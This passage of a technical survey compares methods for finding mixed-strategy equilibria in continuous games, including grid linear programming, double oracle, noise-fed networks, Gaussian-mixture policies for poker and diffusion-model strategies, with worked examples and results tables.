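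The gain is far below the theoretical limit, because a change that fools one network usually fools the others as well. The first network has a risk of 51.28%. If none of the others has a lower risk, four networks could at best reduce the risk to 12.8%, an accuracy of about 87%.

Another difficulty is that people train on a different game from the one they care about. The share of wrong answers has no useful gradient, so both players usually train on a smooth substitute. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that using the same substitute for both players is a fundamental flaw. If the substitute is an upper bound on the error, minimising it helps the defender, but an attacker who maximises it may not cause any errors. The thesis proves that the two players need different objectives to keep guarantees about the actual error, which means the game is no longer zero-sum.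 Finding an exact equilibrium of the substitute game would therefore not be enough to solve the original game.

One can also compute a mixture over networks that are already trained. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), an attacker prepares adversarial images on its own network, and a defender chooses whether to use a network with a defence or one without. In one of these games, the defender uses the defended network 88.27% of the time at equilibrium and the undefended one 11.73% of the time. Including the undefended network makes sense because the attacker prepares its images on a defended network 95.82% of the time. This equilibrium can be computed from a small payoff table, without moving any particles. The paper predicts larger gains from mixing defences that work in different ways.

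### Why mixtures of networks stay small

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a hundred of them have about 1.1 billion, which a modern graphics processor can store. The obstacle is training time. In the experiments by Meunier and colleagues, training took about 4 times as long with two networks as with one, 8 times with three and 12 times with four. Every attack requires gradients from all the networks in the mixture, and every network requires its own passes through the data, so training time should grow roughly as the square of the number of networks. A mixture of 100 networks would then take about 10,000 times as long to train as one network.

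The theory of particle methods mostly concerns clouds with enough particles to approximate the mean-field limit. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of complete networks can't include enough networks for that, and ask whether particular architectures could help. A mixture of two to five networks depends on ordinary training to find good parameters for each network, and the mixture weights can only shift probability among those networks. By contrast, the 100 neurons in Wang and Chizat's classifier are described by 400 numbers, including their weights.

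## Choosing between particles and other ways to find a mixed equilibrium

Particle methods follow the gradient of the payoff, so they can miss an equilibrium strategy if no particle starts close enough to reach it. Other methods need only payoff values, and two of them guarantee an approximate equilibrium. When a strategy has only one or two coordinates, the oldest of these methods is hard to improve on.

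### Linear programming on a grid

Choose points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_m$, compute the table of payoffs $f(x_i,y_j)$, and find the x-player's probabilities $a_i$ by solving

$$\min_{a,\,v}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_i f(x_i,y_j)\le v\ \text{ for every }j,\qquad a_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i a_i=1.$$

The constraints force $v$ to be at least the payoff of every reply $y_j$, so minimising $v$ gives the mixture with the best guarantee. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program. Its dual gives the y-player's probabilities, and standard solvers return both players' probabilities.

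In Wang and Chizat's circle game, eight equally spaced points per player include all four equilibrium strategies, so a table of 64 payoffs gives the exact equilibrium, although the finer grid of ten points did not.

A computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, as *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) notes. Finding Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete for finite games in general, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, but this doesn't imply that zero-sum games are slow to solve. The x-player in a zero-sum game only has to minimise its worst-case payoff, which is a convex function of its own probabilities. In a general game, the equilibrium conditions must account for each player's separate payoffs, so they contain products of the two players'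 unknown probabilities.

The hardness results for zero-sum games in the section on gradient descent-ascent are about local equilibria in single strategies, not mixed equilibria, when the number of coordinates is large. Linear programming is limited by the size of the payoff table. With 100 points per coordinate, a game with two coordinates per player has $10^8$ payoffs, which take up about 800 megabytes. With three coordinates per player, it has $10^{12}$ payoffs, or 8 terabytes.

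A grid can also miss narrow peaks in the payoff. Kubíček and colleagues use a test game on $[-2,2]$ in which both players should mix $-1$ and $1$, and the payoff has a bump of height 1 and width about 0.1 at each. A grid point 0.05 away from a peak earns about 0.12 less than the peak. Because the grid equilibrium is exact for the grid, you can only detect this loss by searching between the grid points.

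If the payoff is a polynomial and each strategy is a single number from an interval, no grid is needed. The game is separable, so only the averages of powers of $x$ and $y$ matter. No reply beats $v$ exactly when a certain polynomial is nonnegative on an interval, and this condition can be expressed using sums of squares. Pablo Parrilo showed in 2006 that this turns the game into a semidefinite program, which generalises a linear program and can be solved with standard software.

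### Adding best replies to a small game

The double oracle method avoids filling a whole grid. It starts with a few strategies per player and adds more only where they help.

1. Solve the game restricted to the current strategies by linear programming.
2. Find each player's best reply to the other's mixture, searching the full strategy set.
3. Subtract the payoffs of the two replies to get the Nikaido-Isoda error, and stop if it is at most $\varepsilon$.
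4. Otherwise, add both replies to the lists and repeat.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed the method for finite games in 2003. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, extended it to continuous payoffs on compact sets. Starting from the false answer $(\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$ in the circle game, it takes three rounds:

| Round | x-strategies | y-strategies | Solution of the small game | Best replies | Error |
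|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 against 1/8, payoff −2 | x: 3/8, y: 5/8 | 4 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/8, 5/8 | 3/8 against 5/8, payoff 2 | x: 7/8, y: 5/8 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/8, 7/8 | 1/8, 5/8 | even mixtures, payoff 0 | no gain for either player | 0 |

In round 1, the y-player's search finds the strategy half a turn away that gradient steps could not reach. The best replies here happen to be exact equilibrium strategies. The first replies from $(0,0)$, $x=\tfrac5{12}$ and $y=\tfrac1{12}$, are not equilibrium strategies, so the method needs more rounds.

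A polynomial game from Parrilo's paper, which Adam and colleagues also use, shows the more typical course. With the sign changed so that $x$ minimises, the payoff on $[-1,1]$ is

$$f(x,y)=2x^2+2xy^2-5xy+y.$$

At equilibrium, the x-player always plays 0.2, the y-player plays 1 with probability 0.78 and $-1$ otherwise, and the value is 0.48. If the method starts from $(0,1)$, the x-player's reply is 0.75 and the error is 1.125. In round 2, the x-player switches to 0.75, the y-player's reply of $-1$ is worth 5.375, and the error rises to 5.5. In round 3, the x-player mixes 0 and 0.75, and the error is 0.28. After that, each new x-strategy halves the interval around 0.2, and the error falls by a factor of four per round, to below $10^{-6}$ in round 13.

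The error can therefore rise before it falls, and the final mixture may use two neighbouring strategies where the equilibrium uses one. A particle method would move a single particle to 0.2 instead.

Adam and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon>0$ the method stops after finitely many rounds. When the payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a reply within a distance $r$ of a listed strategy gains at most $Lr$, because at the small game's equilibrium neither player gains by switching to a strategy already on their list. If the error is above $\varepsilon$, at least one player's reply gains more than $\varepsilon/2$, so it lies more than $\varepsilon/(2L)$ from everything on that player's list. Only finitely many points that far apart fit into a compact set, so the method must stop.

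In the circle game, the bound from this argument is about 1,000 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.1$, far more than the three above. The bound grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Adam and colleagues leave the actual speed as an open problem, but in their experiments the method was much faster than fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past choices.

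The method doesn't require knowing the size of the support in advance, which is useful because, as *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) notes, bounds on that size exist only for special classes of games. But it needs a global search in every round, since a gradient search from the current strategies would have ended the method in round 1.

Some payoffs allow an exact search for a best reply even in many dimensions. In the Colonel Blotto game, two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever invests more in a battlefield wins it. In Adam and colleagues' version, the payoff on a battlefield rises linearly with the difference between the two investments until the difference reaches a threshold. They compute best replies with a mixed-integer linear program, while Wang and colleagues' DiffNash paper uses a grid and dynamic programming. In that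 paper, the method stopped after 21 rounds with 42 strategies for six battlefields, and after 12 rounds with 50 strategies for ten. The errors were about $10^{-14}$, which is zero up to rounding. Since the payoff is piecewise linear and its kinks lie on the grid, some best reply is always on the grid, so these are also the errors in the full game.

### A network that turns noise into actions

If neither gradients nor a global search is available, one can train a neural network to produce the mixture. In *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2022), each player has a network that maps random noise to an action. Because the action varies with the noise, the network's parameters $\theta$ determine a distribution over actions.

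To train it, they draw a random direction $z$ in parameter space, evaluate the player's payoff $U$ at two nearby settings of the parameters, and step along

$$\frac{U(\theta+\sigma z)-U(\theta-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z.$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed $U$, so the method can treat the game as a black box. It takes many steps because each one uses little information. In a Blotto game with three battlefields, the plots of the learned strategies go up to 180 million steps, for networks with only two layers of ten neurons.

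The network needed two or more noise inputs to do well in Blotto. Three investments that add up to a fixed budget have two degrees of freedom, and the equilibrium spreads over a two-dimensional region. With no noise, the network played a pure strategy and did badly. With one noise input, it did only slightly better, because a smooth function of one variable traces a curve, which has no area.

They also tested an auction of three chopsticks, in which a pair is worth a dollar and a single chopstick is worth nothing. An auction is not zero-sum, but it poses the same problem of representing a mixture. The known equilibrium is uniform on the two-dimensional surface of a tetrahedron, and two noise inputs worked about as well as a larger number, even though each bid has three coordinates. The dimension of the equilibrium's support therefore seems to matter more than the dimension of the strategy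 set.

The network is better than particles for continuous supports and worse for isolated points. Its output varies continuously with the noise, so a network that should mix only $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac78$ will also produce some points in between. The network can also take additional inputs. Martin and Sandholm trained one on Blotto games with random budgets that both players can see, and it handles every pair of budgets, whereas a list of particles solves the game for only one pair.

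Training has no general guarantee because the problem is nonconvex in the parameters, as it is for particles. In the games tested, plain simultaneous gradient steps were enough, and more elaborate updates did not improve the results.

### Gaussian mixtures for games with many decisions

In poker, a player makes several decisions, each with different information, so a pure strategy must specify an action for every situation the player may face. Each particle would have to be a full strategy of this kind, in practice a whole neural network, so only a few particles would be feasible.

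In September 2026, Kubíček and colleagues proposed storing a separate mixture for each decision instead. Their method, Magnetic Mixture Policy Optimization, uses one network that outputs the means, standard deviations and probabilities of a few Gaussians for each decision. The player draws one of the Gaussians and then an action from it. The network learns from games against itself, raising the probability of actions that did better than expected. Fixed choices such as folding have no Gaussian.

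The method penalises both the probabilities and the Gaussians for moving away from a reference strategy called the magnet, which it periodically replaces with the current strategy. For a single Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is $\eta\,(m-m_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $m$ is the current mean, $m_0$ is the magnet's mean and $\eta$ sets the strength. Solving the penalised game and moving the magnet to the solution is therefore a proximal point step of size $\sigma^2/\eta$, which moves towards the equilibrium in cases where plain gradient steps would circle it.

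Kubíček and colleagues prove that in convex-concave games this process converges to a strategy pair with an error of at most $\tfrac12(M_1+M_2)\sigma^2$, where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the largest curvatures of the payoff in each player's action. These games have pure equilibria, so the theorem covers only games that don't need a mixture, and no theorem covers the full method.

They compared it with policy space response oracles, a version of double oracle that trains a new network for every best reply. In sequential games, including small poker games with continuous bets, their method matched or beat the baseline's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. They note that the baseline gets closer to equilibrium with longer training, because it keeps adding Gaussians while their method has a fixed number.

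The largest test was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The network used five Gaussians for the bet size and trained for four days on one graphics processor. Over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker competition, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a statistical tie. A poker-specific search for a strong reply lost heavily to the network, but such a search gives only a lower bound on the error.

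Two of the paper's criticisms are about particle methods. The first is that nobody has extended them to sequential games, which matches the published work and is a good reason to prefer Gaussian mixtures there. The second is that no particle may start close enough to an equilibrium strategy to reach it. The paper's own Gaussian-mixture method has this problem just as much. In the game with bumps at $-1$ and $1$, if every Gaussian starts above 1, none is likely to reach $-1$, and the method needed three Gaussians to find the two strategies reliably. The remedy for both methods is to use more particles or Gaussians than the equilibrium needs.

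The paper also criticises grids. In one game, a six-point grid did better than finer ones, but only because the training included an entropy term that pushes the probabilities towards uniform. A linear program has no such term. The paper has no experiments with particle methods, although its one-shot games would have suited them. Kubíček and colleagues expect methods that work directly on a payoff table to beat theirs on small games.

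### Diffusion models as mixed strategies

DiffNash, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, represents each player's mixture with a diffusion model that turns noise into an action in 20 small steps. It updates the players in rounds.

1. Draw actions from the current model.
2. Estimate what each action earns against a sample of the opponent's actions.
3. Retrain the model on the drawn actions, multiplying the training loss of each by $e^{u/\eta}$, where $u$ is its estimated payoff to the player.

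With perfect training, the new density is proportional to the old one times $e^{u/\eta}$. This is the multiplicative weight update from the particle methods, except that the model can generate new actions instead of only reweighting old ones. To save computation, DiffNash reuses the opponent's earlier actions, correcting for how likely the current model is to produce them. In one test, this cut the number of network evaluations by about a third. The final strategy is the average over all rounds.

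One test used a forest game in which guards choose where to patrol and attackers choose where to cut trees, with up to ten coordinates per player. DiffNash had the smallest average error in all six versions of the game. Moving a guard slightly usually doesn't change who gets caught, so the payoff's gradient is zero almost everywhere. DiffFP, a rival diffusion method, follows that gradient, and its guards got stuck. Particles that follow gradients would probably get stuck too, so this result is the paper's strongest evidence against using them in games with flat payoffs.

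The other test used Blotto games. In the band games, the payoff is built so that the equilibrium fills a narrow band of allocations. The table gives the average errors.

| Battlefields | Equilibrium | Best method without diffusion | DiffFP | DiffNash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | symmetric | 6.807 | 0.919 | 0.942 |
| 10 | symmetric | 7.233 | 1.506 | 1.724 |
| 6 | band | 0.688 | 1.038 | 0.501 |
| 10 | band | 0.696 | 1.446 | 0.531 |

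Wang and colleagues report that DiffNash reduces the error by 24.7% relative to the strongest rival. This equals the reduction in total error across the four games compared with DiffFP. DiffNash had slightly higher error than DiffFP in both symmetric games, but clearly lower error than every rival in both band games. The 35.6% reduction they report for the forests is also in total error, but against a different rival, and there DiffNash leads in every game.

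In the symmetric games, all the learned strategies were far worse than the double oracle solutions, whose error was zero up to rounding. Wang and colleagues used double oracle only for reference solutions because, they say, an exact search for best replies is rarely available in high dimensions. That reason is fair for the forest game, but anyone who has such a search should use double oracle.

The experiments include no particle method, so they don't show that diffusion models beat particles. The reference solutions are lists of weighted points, with 42 and 50 points in the symmetric games and 1,200 in the band games. A moderate number of particles can therefore represent these equilibria, but the experiments don't test whether a particle method would find them.

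### Which method to use

The Gaussian mixture is the only one of these methods designed for games in which the players make many decisions in sequence. For a single decision, the natural first choice is linear programming in one or two dimensions, and double oracle whenever a reliable global search exists. Particles suit problems with more coordinates, useful gradients and an equilibrium on fairly few points. Without gradients or a global search, a network or diffusion model may be the only practical option, but the lack of both also makes its error hard to measure.

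The methods also combine well. After a particle run, a linear program on the final positions gives them equilibrium weights that no longer cycle. If a global search then finds a better reply, one can add it as a new particle and continue. All the methods need such a search to check the final answer, so the best-reply column below covers only what the computation itself needs.

| Method | Coordinates per strategy | Payoff gradients | Global best reply | Decision points | Support it suits | Guarantee |
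|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming on a grid | 1 or 2, perhaps 3 | no | no | one | any, up to the grid spacing | yes, if the grid is fine enough |
| Double oracle | any, if the search is exact | no | yes, every round | one | small or medium | yes, for any chosen error |
| Particles that move and change weight | up to 32 in tests | yes | no | one | a few points | only from a close start |
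| Particles with noise (PAPAL) | no fixed limit | yes | no | one | spread out | yes, but possibly after a very long run |
| Network fed with noise | up to 3 in tests | no | no | one, with observations | curves and surfaces | none in general |
| Gaussian mixture | 1 per decision in poker | no | no | many | a few actions per decision | only for one Gaussian in convex-concave games |
| Diffusion model | up to 10 in zero-sum tests | no | no | one | many clusters or a continuous region | none for the trained model |
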